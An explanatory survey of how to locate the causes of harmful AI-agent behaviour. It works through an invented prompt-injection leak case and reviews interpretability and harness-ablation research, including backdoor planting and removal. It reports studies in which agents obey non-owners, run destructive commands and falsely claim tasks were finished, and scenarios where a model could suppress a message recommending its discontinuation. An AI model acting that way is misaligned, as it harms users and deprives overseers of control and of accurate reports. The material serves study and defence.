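# The smallest system boundary that explains harmful AI behaviour, and who can correct it

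## What it means for a system boundary to explain a harm

AI systems that act on people's behalf, for instance by sending email or editing files, are usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from text to write the next part of a reply or a command. Other software gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands, and an organisation decides which files and tools the model and software may use. When such a system does harm, an investigator has to decide whether to examine the model alone, the model with its software, or the organisation that deployed them. The system boundary is the line between the parts she counts as the system and the parts she treats as its surroundings.

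The practical aim is to find a boundary that accounts for the harm and is small enough to act on. If the boundary is very narrow, it may leave out a part that was necessary for the harm to happen. A very wide boundary will include the cause somewhere but gives an engineer little help in choosing what to change. Researchers disagree about where the right boundary usually lies.

### The leaked file

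An invented case makes the problem easier to handle. A company gives its staff an office assistant, an AI system that reads documents, keeps notes and writes email. One afternoon it sends a confidential file to an outsider. Five conditions hold at the time:

- **M**: the model tends to follow instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads;
- **S**: the assistant may send email outside the company;
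- **A**: approval is off, so nobody looks at a message before it goes;
- **D**: a document in the task carries a planted instruction to send the file to an outside address;
- **N**: a note that the assistant saved earlier repeats the instruction.

The leak (L) occurs when M, S and A all hold and at least one of D and N holds. In symbols, L = M ∧ S ∧ A ∧ (D ∨ N), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". How the note came to exist does not matter here, because the case treats the five conditions as switches that somebody could set separately before the assistant starts work.

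Each condition concerns a component, meaning any part that someone can change separately. Components include prompts, tools, permissions, rules, human checks and even groups of neurons in the model. The document and the note are state, information that persists and affects later behaviour. Outgoing email is an action channel, a route by which the system changes something outside itself. The harness is the software around the model, which builds its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools and applies checks. In this case, the harness loaded the note, passed the message to the mail server and skipped the approval step. Someone who reports that "the model leaked the file" has drawn the boundary around M and treated everything else as surroundings.

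### Sets that produce the leak and sets that stop it

A sufficient set is a group of parts that together produce the harm while everything else stays at a stated baseline. The baseline here is an assistant with none of the five conditions: its model ignores planted instructions, its email stays inside the company, a person checks each message, and the document and notes are harmless. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives 32 combinations. The leak needs M, S and A, and only four combinations include all three. One of those four has neither D nor N, so no instruction reaches the model and the file doesn't leak. The file leaks in the other three, which are {M, S, A, D}, {M, S, A, N} and the full set of five.

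Removing either D or N from the full set leaves a four-member set that still produces the leak, but removing any further member prevents it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member means it is no longer sufficient, so the case has two minimal sufficient sets, {M, S, A, D} and {M, S, A, N}.

The analysis of prevention starts with all five conditions as they were on the day of the harm. A blocking set is a group of parts such that removing or replacing them together prevents the harm.

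| Change made before the run | Does the file leak? |
|---|---|
| The model ignores planted instructions (M removed) | No |
| Email stays inside the company (S removed) | No |
| A person checks the message and refuses it (A removed) | No |
| The document is clean (D removed) | Yes, through the note |
| The note is gone (N removed) | Yes, through the document |
| The document is clean and the note is gone (D and N removed) | No |

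The minimal blocking sets are therefore {M}, {S}, {A} and {D, N}. Retraining the model and cleaning the document would also stop the leak, but {M, D} is not minimal because retraining is enough by itself.

Removing D alone changes nothing, but D still matters because, without the note, the file would have gone out only if the document was there. An investigator who removes one part at a time from the original run will clear both the document and the note, and will then have no instruction that explains the leak. Backups of this kind are a large part of why philosophers have written formal definitions of actual cause. The order of testing can also mislead. If she starts with all five conditions and permanently discards each one whose removal doesn't stop the leak, she ends with {M, S, A, N} if she tests the document first and {M, S, A, D} if she tests the note first.

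Every blocking set must share at least one member with every sufficient set, because a sufficient set left intact could still produce the harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves a precise version of this for neural networks, where the sets consist of parts of the network's computation. The smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest sufficient set, and the smallest set that shares a member with every sufficient set is a smallest blocking set. In the office case, the minimal blocking sets are {M}, {S}, {A} and {D, N}, so a smallest sufficient set has four members: M, S, A and either D or N. A smallest blocking set has one member, which can be M, S or A. The pair {D, N} is larger but still minimal, because neither D nor N is a blocking set alone.

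The proof requires monotonicity, which means that adding parts to a set that already produces the harm must never stop it from doing so. The leak meets this condition, but it might not in a slightly different harness. For example, a filter might halt the assistant whenever the same instruction appears twice. The document and the note together would then trigger the filter, and a careful employee who deleted the note would cause the leak.

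Without monotonicity even "minimal" splits into several meanings, and Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to separate four of them. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂;
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁;
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂;
- v₆ outputs x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with this operation, and the duplicates cancel, so the result is always x₂. A subset of components is faithful if it also gives x₂.

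A faithful set is quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its members breaks it. This requirement is so weak that the full set of six meets it, even though v₆ is idle. A set is locally minimal if removing any single member breaks it. {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful alone. Subset-minimality rules out such cases by requiring that no smaller subset be faithful, and {v₂, v₄} qualifies. A cardinally minimal set has the fewest members of any faithful set, here {v₁}. When the condition is monotone, a set that stays faithful after losing two members would also stay faithful after losing either one, so local minimality and subset-minimality coincide. For the leaked file, then, it is enough to test removing one member at a time from each candidate set.

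### Testing a part

An intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value and lets the others run as they would. Ablation is an intervention that removes a part or sets it to a neutral value. An appendix to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, gives the two definitions that most tests using interventions rely on. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test sufficiency, researchers usually run the model on an input without the relevant information, copy in the component's activity from a run that had it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

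By these definitions, M, S and A are each necessary for the leak, D and N are not, and no single condition is sufficient from the all-clear baseline. An engineer could apply the same procedure outside the model by taking an ordinary run with a clean document and harmless notes, then pasting in the saved note from the bad afternoon. The file would go out, and she might well report that the note was sufficient. She would be right, but only because M, S and A were already in place in her test company. From a baseline that includes those three, {N} and {D} are each sufficient sets. From a baseline that includes the permissive settings and the poisoned document, {M} is sufficient. Two investigators can therefore name different causes and both be right about their own experiments, so a claim that some part is sufficient means little without a statement of what stayed fixed.

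The choice of neutral value is another difficulty. Hadad and colleagues looked for small faithful circuits in image-recognition networks while fixing everything outside the circuit at zero or at its average value. They then let those outside values vary over whatever the network could produce for inputs in a continuous region. Depending on the dataset and the replacement value, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits still matched the full network. A search that certified the match over the whole range reached 100 per cent with circuits of similar size, but it took about three to ninety minutes, compared with under a second for the ordinary search. The third row of the office case depends on a similar assumption. Turning approval back on blocks the leak only if the reviewer notices the problem, and the reviewer could also be someone tired who passes everything.

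### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask what went wrong with the assistant may want any of three things:

- **What produced the harm?** The sufficient sets bear on this. The model's tendency belongs to both of them, and so do the permission to send and the missing approval.
- **What change would prevent it?** The blocking sets answer this, and they offer four minimal choices.
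- **Who may make that change?** Neither kind of set contains the answer, which depends on contracts, job descriptions and law.

The answers can differ. M may look like the most interesting cause, but the company probably bought the model and cannot retrain it. An administrator could turn on approval the same afternoon. That makes A a convenient place to intervene, but it doesn't mean the administrator caused the problem. She may also lack correction authority, the recognised power to change that setting. Blocking sets also differ in what they protect against. Cleaning the document and deleting the note would have saved this file, but the rest of the system would be unchanged when the next planted instruction arrived.

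Researchers in several fields ask versions of these questions. In circuit discovery, they look inside a model for the parts responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two strands of this work. One looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a whole collection of queries, and the other traces how a model reached its decision on one particular query. For the office assistant, the first would explain why it follows planted instructions at all, and the second why it sent this file. In failure attribution, researchers search the record of a run, often one with several AI agents, for the agent and the step that made it fail. Accident analysis, which is older than AI, focuses mostly on rules, checks and management decisions.

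### Why a Markov blanket does not settle the matter

Another body of work draws boundaries without reference to harm. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's 1988 work on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm and a neighbour, John, who has promised to ring if he hears it. John has tinnitus and sometimes rings when the alarm is silent. The blanket of his call is the alarm and the tinnitus, so someone who knows the state of both learns nothing more about whether John will ring from finding out that there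 was a burglar.

Some theorists use the same construct to say where an organism or agent ends. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), the blanket lies between internal and external states and consists of sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which they do not. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay on the forum LessWrong motivated partly by AI containment, similarly divides the boundary into perception and action. It allows for leaks in real boundaries and measures them as information that crosses between inside and outside without passing through the proper channel. This gives a sensible outline of the assistant as an agent, with its incoming documents on the perception side, its email tool on the action side, and the model and its notes inside.

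Researchers disagree about how far a Markov blanket marks a real boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a blanket is a feature of the scientist's chosen diagram, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further philosophical premises. In their example of the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the same spinal neurons. This makes the hammer a co-parent of the command and so part of the command's blanket, though nobody would call it part of the patient. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the statistical and physical uses are one construct in two mathematical settings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections, including that one system seems to have many blankets, to an earlier focus on static blankets.

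The dispute matters less for explaining a harm than it might seem. In a network of the office case, with arrows from M, S, A, D and N to the leak, the leak's blanket consists of all five conditions. M and D have the same place in it, although removing M stops the leak and removing D alone does not. M's blanket also contains the document, for the same reason that the patient's blanket contained the hammer. The diagram is the same on an afternoon when nothing leaks, because a blanket shows which variables carry information about which others. To find out what made the difference on the afternoon of the leak, somebody has to change a condition and run the assistant again.

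## The view that the explanation lies inside the model

The narrowest boundary that researchers commonly draw encloses only a few parts of the model. Suppose one company puts a model into an office assistant, another puts the same model into a customer-service line, and a third has it write code. All three get the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. If the model tends to follow planted instructions, all three products will have that tendency. Each company that investigates its own incident will find a different document, tool and permission involved, and only an explanation inside the model covers all the incidents. Turning on approval in one office protects only that office, while a repair to the model reaches every user with the next version, including companies that never noticed anything wrong.

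This argument holds only if the tendency sits in a small, identifiable part of the model and the same part is at work in different tasks. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) maps, layer by layer, where an intervention changes a model's compliance with planted instructions (condition M of the leaked file). It places the mechanism in a compact part of late-layer activity. According to *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), some parts of a model detect harmful content, others adjust the strength of the signal, and others turn it into a refusal. This arrangement recurs across models and offers a place to strengthen refusals.

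### Choosing a measure and a contrast

Researchers call such a part a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each position separately.

The search starts with a measure of the behaviour, which researchers build from the model's logits. A logit is the score a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studies why models claim high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers had two small models answer factual questions and then rate their own confidence from 0 to 99. Their measure was the average logit of six high ratings, from 70 to 99, minus the average logit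 of six low ones, from 0 to 30. An intervention that simply broke the model could lower the logits of the high ratings without making the model any less confident, and the subtraction guards against mistaking that for success.

The next step is to create a pair of inputs that differ only in the factor being studied. Zhao and colleagues paired an input containing the model's own wrong answer with an otherwise identical input containing the correct answer. By convention, the first is the "clean" run and the second is the "corrupted" run, even though the second contains the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues kept the cases in which the substitution made the model's confidence drop sharply.

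Testing every connection by experiment would take too long, because the smaller of their two graphs has 527,743. They therefore estimated the importance of each connection, from component a to component b, with a formula:

score(a → b) = (1/m) Σₖ [∂L/∂input_b at point k] · [out_a(clean) − out_a(corrupted)]

L is the confidence measure. The first bracket is how strongly L responds to a small change in what b receives, and the second is the difference in a's output between the two runs. Zhao and colleagues averaged the first bracket over m = 5 points between the two runs. Measuring at only one point can be misleading, because a component that is already fully active may hardly respond to a small change, even if it matters a lot.

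### Replacing activity

These scores are estimates, so the researchers still have to intervene. In activation patching, they overwrite a component's activity during a run and let the rest of the model continue from there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes patching a component, which changes what every later component receives from it, from patching one connection, which changes what a single later component receives. Researchers usually test whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour by copying its activity from the clean run into the corrupted one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score replies, also supports copying in the other direction, which tests which components the behaviour needs.

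A researcher also has to choose the replacement value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists zeros, the average over a dataset and activity from another input. It also describes a variant in which researchers add random noise to the input, then copy clean activity into the noisy run to see what restores the behaviour. Zeros are the simplest, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary, and that zeros and noise can both push a model far outside its usual activity. Averages and values from another input stay closer to normal. They also delete less, because they remove only what varies between the comparison inputs. This helps a researcher who wants to remove one task and leave ordinary grammar alone.

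Those two gentler choices can still give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that one inserts the average activity, while the other averages the effects of many separate replacements. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the rest, and a later component squares that output. If the first component's output is replaced with its average, 0, which it never produces, the later component outputs 0. If it is replaced with values taken from real inputs, the later component outputs 1 every time. A circuit's scores can therefore depend on the replacement value. Other parts of a model also sometimes compensate for a missing part.

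### The set alone and the model without it

With a candidate circuit in hand, researchers run it with the rest of the model suppressed, and then run the model with the circuit removed. If B is the measured behaviour, Zhao and colleagues' two scores are:

faithfulness = (B_circuit alone − B_corrupted) / (B_clean − B_corrupted) × 100%

necessity = (B_clean − B_without circuit) / B_clean × 100%

They call the second score completeness. A faithfulness of 100 per cent means the circuit alone restores the full clean behaviour, and 0 per cent means it does no better than the corrupted run. The first formula tests for a sufficient set and the second for a blocking set, but both give a degree rather than a yes or no. The two percentages are on slightly different scales, because the first is measured up from the corrupted run and the second down towards zero.

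About 2,000 to 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 per cent of those in either model, were enough to bring faithfulness above 70 per cent. With more connections, it levelled off above 85 per cent. The circuit carries most of the confidence signal, but not all of it. Removing the top 3,000 connections reduced the signal by 74 to 79 per cent in the four settings that the researchers tested. In one of these, the measure fell by 7.92 from a starting value of 10.05.

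The researchers then took the ten highest-scoring components and replaced the activity of each with its value from the corrupted run. Several early MLP blocks with high scores had no effect when replaced alone, which suggests they only relay the signal. For one model and dataset, the ten separate effects added up to about 20.3, roughly twice the entire signal, but replacing all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. The components share pathways, so replacing one often removes the same signal as replacing another.

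The leaked file works the same way. Removing M, S or A alone prevents one leak, so adding up the separate tests gives three prevented leaks, but removing all three together prevents only one. An engineer therefore can't calculate each component's percentage of the blame by adding up single ablations.

### Does the circuit carry over?

The case for a boundary inside the model depends heavily on the same components recurring across different inputs, and the confidence study is encouraging on this point. For the Qwen model, eight of the top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets. For a larger Qwen model, two sets shared nine of the top ten. Changing the wording of the confidence question had more effect, leaving between six and eight of the original ten. Prompts differ at least that much between products, so a developer should expect a circuit to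 carry over in part.

In a further check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer of the same type, and then with an unrelated phrase of similar length. Confidence fell about as far as it had with the correct answer, and seven to ten of the same components were identified. The circuit therefore seems to raise the model's confidence in whatever it has just said, correct or not, and isn't a faulty truth detector.

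To test a repair, the researchers weakened the overconfident signal in the ten components and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For the Llama model on one dataset, the gap fell from 0.570 to 0.020. Replacing the components' activity with an average worked about as well there (0.018) but hardly helped on a second dataset, where the gap fell from 0.171 to 0.166. The researchers also tried Platt scaling, an old statistical method that adjusts the model's reported scores afterwards. It came closer to perfect calibration than the best internal repair in all four comparisons. However, it needed labelled answers from each dataset, and the researchers fitted it on one half of the data and tested it on the other. They present the internal repair as a complement to such methods. A fault may therefore be easier to correct from outside the model even when its circuit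 is well mapped.

### SafeSeek and planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. Backdoors suit this kind of research because the experimenters know exactly which behaviour they planted. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in each of two models with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights). When triggered, the first made the model refuse ordinary requests, the second made it produce harmful text, and the third made it mislabel news articles.

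SafeSeek learns the circuit where Zhao and colleagues ranked connections. Every unit, here a single neuron in the broad sense of one output of a weight matrix, gets an adjustable number zᵤ. A standard curve turns zᵤ into a value mᵤ between 0 and 1, and the unit stays in the circuit if mᵤ is above 0.5. In its basic form, the method looks for values that minimise

E[D(full model, masked model)] + λ Σ mᵤ

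D measures how far the masked model's output probabilities differ from the full model's, E averages this over the inputs, and the second term adds λ for every unit kept. The cut-off at 0.5 makes learning difficult because a tiny change in zᵤ usually doesn't change which units are kept. Yu and colleagues therefore apply the cut-off when they run the model but ignore it when they calculate how to adjust the numbers.

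For backdoors, the researchers learn two masks at once. The first must keep nearly the whole model, and the model must behave normally with this mask even when the trigger is present. The second must keep as few units as possible while the model still produces the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Learning the masks took 100 examples and about half an hour of computing. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which each backdoor worked, before and after the researchers removed the units that the first mask leaves out.

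| Model and backdoor | Units removed | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful text | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful text | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

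General ability mostly held up. In the first row, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent. This check is essential because a method that removes a backdoor can also disable the model. That happened in one of the paper's controls, where Yu and colleagues learned the masks without the strict cut-off and both the refusal backdoor and the mathematics score fell to zero.

The weakest result is for the wrong-label backdoor in Llama, which still worked on 30.1 per cent of triggered inputs from a different news source. Its trigger was a poetic style of writing, which is harder to define precisely than a fixed phrase.

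The second mask selects the units needed to run the refusal backdoor with everything else switched off. This set is larger, at about 1.7 per cent of Llama's units and about 6.8 per cent of Qwen's. The leak in the office case also took four conditions to produce, though one change was enough to stop it. The sizes also cast some doubt on the paper's claim that backdoor circuits are separate from those behind ordinary abilities. Removing 0.42 per cent of Llama's units leaves at least three-quarters of that 1.7 per cent in the cleaned model, where they do no apparent harm. The backdoor seems to rely on a few units of its own and many that are also used for normal work.

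To repair the models, Yu and colleagues retrained only the units in the backdoor circuit. This brought the refusal backdoor to zero in both models and left 98 per cent of Llama's parameters and 94 per cent of Qwen's unchanged. The result is good evidence that a fault can be repaired inside the model, but this fault was a favourable case. The researchers had implanted it with a thousand training examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and a habit acquired over a model's whole training may be much more spread out.

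The same method can locate units that a model's refusals depend on, which are also a small share of the whole. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where these units are could help an attacker as well as a developer. *SafeEvo* (2026) describes a protective use, which is to find a refusal circuit in a model before safety training and then confine the training to that circuit.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

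Removing any part of a model may do some damage, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself implicate the part that went missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, dealt with this by removing random sets of the same size for comparison. They studied ten models from five families and asked why models invent answers to questions that have none. Their measure, taken before the model writes anything, is

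Δ(x) = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer the question. Its sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6 per cent of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions still had a positive Δ. The models evidently had some information that these questions were unanswerable and often answered anyway.

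Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by attaching a gate to every attention head and MLP block, then adjusting all the gates together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the adjustment twice, first with pressure to close every gate and then with pressure to open every gate. They classed components whose gates stayed open in the first run as promoting commitment, and those whose gates stayed closed in the second as promoting abstention. Together, the two groups made up between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of a model's components (median 5.2). Commitment components tended to be in earlier layers, and the abstention components in later layers were often too weak to reverse the commitment that had built up.

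Removing the commitment components made Δ worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell by 0.17 on average. Removing each of twenty random sets of equal size lowered the score by an average of 0.069, so the circuit matters, but removing any set of that size would have caused about two-fifths of the drop.

Unexpectedly, removing the commitment components flipped 31.7 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent the other way. Deleting them to cure hallucination would therefore have made it worse. The labels reflect how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question, and they don't predict what happens when the component is removed.

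Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced false answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. A better repair left the model unchanged and added a small separate network that reads the circuit's activity and decides whether to abstain. Decisions were then right about 81 per cent of the time, up from 69, and wrongful abstentions fell to 12.7 per cent. A similar network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit stayed at about 69 per cent. This is the study's clearest sign that the circuit's activity is especially useful for deciding when to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues describe their finding as an account of a group of components and don't claim to know what each one does.

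### A stricter test

The tests so far check a circuit in only one version of the model, where everything else is off. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split a model's weights into thousands of simple pieces that add up to the original, and estimate which pieces matter for each input. They then require the model's output on that input to stay the same when the other pieces are removed, fully or partly, in any combination.

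The toy network of Hadad and colleagues illustrates how much this adds. Its six components, combined by exclusive "or", give x₂, and v₁ alone also gives x₂. Adding v₂ to v₁ changes the output to x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, so {v₁} fails the stricter test. The only sets that pass are the full six and the five without the idle v₆. Components that cancel each other out look dispensable when a researcher removes them all together, but they count as important under the stricter test. In effect, the test requires the monotonicity that made the leaked file easy to analyse.

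This demand is meant to ensure that explanations generalise. Without it, a researcher could invent a separate piece for every input, each built to give the right output on that input and ignored on all others. The result would match the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. Such an explanation fails the stricter rule, because putting one input's piece back while the model handles another input would spoil the output. If the rule holds, explanations can also be combined. When the set S₁ explains one input and S₂ explains another, S₁ ∪ S₂ (all the pieces in either) still gives the right output on both. A defender of the inner boundary needs something like this to get from explaining one incident to a general account of the model.

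So far the method has passed only part of its own test. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial assistant. The model used nearly 10,000 pieces, about 205 at each position in the text. Since nobody can try removing every combination of pieces, the researchers sampled some combinations at random and had an optimiser search for the most damaging ones. Random removals raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27 per cent of its training. When the optimiser chose the removals, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of search, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers want better results, but they doubt that complete robustness is the right goal, because an optimiser can combine random noise in otherwise idle circuitry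 to produce damaging effects.

They also rewrote one piece by hand to change how the model completed emoticons. This repair worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. The researchers say they had cherry-picked the task.

### What the experiments hold fixed

Zhao and colleagues measured one score at the end of a short prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues measured another before the first word of a reply. Yu and colleagues judged single replies. None of these tests gave the model tools or saved notes, and what it wrote had no effect in the world. In terms of the leaked file, the experimenters fixed the document and the settings, then looked for the part of M that produces a certain piece of text. Other experiments vary the harness, but they are a separate line of work.

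Defenders of the inner boundary can reply that one output is the right thing to study. The office assistant sent nothing until the model produced a send command, and the document and the note could do harm only by influencing that command. Some evidence suggests that the decision to act is visible inside the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that, before a tool runs, activity in two models indicates whether a tool is needed and how risky the call would be. It leaves open whether changing that activity would change the call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) intervenes on an internal state that governs whether a model starts a tool call.

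The reply is right that M belongs to every sufficient set for the leak, so someone could stop the leak there. But S and A also belong to every sufficient set, and both act after the model has produced its command. A command to delete a folder might be routine on a test machine and disastrous on a live one. If the two prompts were identical, the activity inside the model would be too, so no circuit could distinguish the harmful run from the harmless one. Even the decision to call a tool depends partly on material from outside the model. The internal state described in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* draws on the wording of the request, the tool definitions and the templates for calling them.

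## The view that the explanation includes the harness, stored state and surroundings

Before an assistant sends a confidential file, it has usually taken other steps, such as opening a document, loading its notes or searching a contact list. The result of each step becomes part of the model's next input. Explaining only the final command leaves these steps out, so some researchers try to explain the whole run.

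Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence, or trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is its action, including any tool call, and oₜ is what it then observes. An agent succeeds or fails over the whole sequence of steps, unlike an image classifier, which gives one output per input and so makes its whole mistake in a single answer. For example, a false entry in the agent's notes may have no effect for twenty steps and then determine its action at the twenty-first.

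Only part of the case for this view rests on experiments. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, a review and research agenda, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that methods designed for single predictions suit agents poorly, because early errors spread through later steps and behaviour depends on context. They propose that developers build in ways to trace an agent's decisions from when the goal is set to when the result is evaluated.

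Chaduvula and colleagues tested agents that handled airline customer service and agents that answered questions by searching the web. A second language model read each run's record, without knowing the outcome, and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, and runs with this fault were 49 per cent less likely to succeed. Standard methods for scoring the features of an input could identify the kinds of error associated with failure across many runs, but couldn't reliably find the error in a particular run. These results are only correlations, because the researchers did not repair the state tracking and run the agents again. A hard task might make an agent both lose track and fail.

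Real tools and lasting memory produce harms that are hard to see in a single output. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted it, so someone who read only the final message would have missed the failure. The study is a collection of cases, though, and identifying which part of the system was responsible would require a controlled comparison.

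### Removing one part of the harness

Researchers can also ablate parts of a harness while keeping the model and tasks the same. Gao, Guo and colleagues did this with E-Ledger, a harness for company software whose actions have hidden side effects (*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, 2026). In their example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently changes its priority, so a later transfer that looks permissible breaks company policy.

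E-Ledger stores hidden rules it has learned from earlier runs and keeps a running record of the current task. Its approval layer holds the company's policies as code. The model proposes an action, a separate agent collects the facts the policy depends on, and the code allows the action, requires more evidence or blocks it. The table shows the results of removing each part from the finished harness, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the model.

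| Harness | Tasks completed | Runs within policy | Completed within policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| No stored hidden rules | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| No record of the current task | 75% | 90% | 65% |
| No code approval | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Without code approval, the agent completed as many tasks as before but broke policy more often, even though the policy was still in its instructions. Tracking completed work alone would not have revealed the change. The share of runs within policy fell from 95 to 90 per cent, but the test had only 20 tasks, so this is a difference of one task. Gao and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared agents that had no such harness with agents using E-Ledger before it had learned any hidden rules. With E-Ledger, the share of runs within policy rose for all four models, in one case from 55 to 95 per cent, though completion fell for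 three of them. That comparison adds the whole harness at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the approval layer.

Losing the stored rules did more damage than losing the approval code. The code checks transfers only against the state it receives, so it will approve a forbidden transfer if that state doesn't include the change in the equipment's priority. An explanation that includes the approval code but not the stored state would miss this cause of failure.

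In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated science experiments, using a harness with three removable parts. Skill cards added written knowledge to the prompt, action checks rejected invalid commands, and a memory held what the agent had already observed. A drop in the overall score doesn't show much about how a part contributed, so they also counted the particular error that each part was meant to prevent. Over 241 tasks, removing the cards raised the number of tasks with a wrong fact or answer from 4 to 28. Removing the memory raised the number with repeated, pointless observations from 14 to 48.

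Without the checks, the agent committed itself in 30 tasks to an object that the rules would have forbidden. With the checks, it never did, because they block exactly those commitments. More informatively, after the checks were removed, 16 tasks newly ended with a score of −100, which marks a fatal mistake. In 12 of them, the forbidden action itself brought the score to −100. After the memory was removed, by contrast, some of the new fatal failures involved no repeated observations, so losing the memory may have caused harm in another way.

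Wang and colleagues tried every combination of the three parts. The average score fell from 85.2 with the complete harness to 37.7 at the lowest, and removing parts together always lowered the score more than removing any one of them alone. They ran each reduced harness only once.

What counted as one part was also unclear. When the researchers removed the memory, they hid it from the model, but the action checks kept using it. They left the agent's operating rules in place because removing them would have disrupted its normal operation and required them to choose a boundary by hand. Harness ablation works best on parts that engineers have already separated, which aren't necessarily the parts that matter most.

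### Changing one feature of the environment

A developer chooses the harness but often has little control over the messages and files that an agent encounters. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how such surroundings affect unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. They built 11 simulated environments, some of them variations on the same scenario. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system.

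The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal:

- whether the model had a stated goal;
- whether that goal conflicted with people's goals;
- whether someone threatened to replace or restrict the model;
- whether a person would review its actions;
- whether the unsanctioned action would work;
- whether its reasoning was supposedly private.

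The other six factors were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or consult people, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label for the model's reasoning. Some belong to the harness and others to the world around it.

For each run, the researchers drew the factors' values independently at random, so that they could separate the effects. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted this equation:

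P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

The number b is the starting level for each model in each environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the contribution of factor i at its current value. The equation measures effects as changes in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds, so they count as effects of about the same size.

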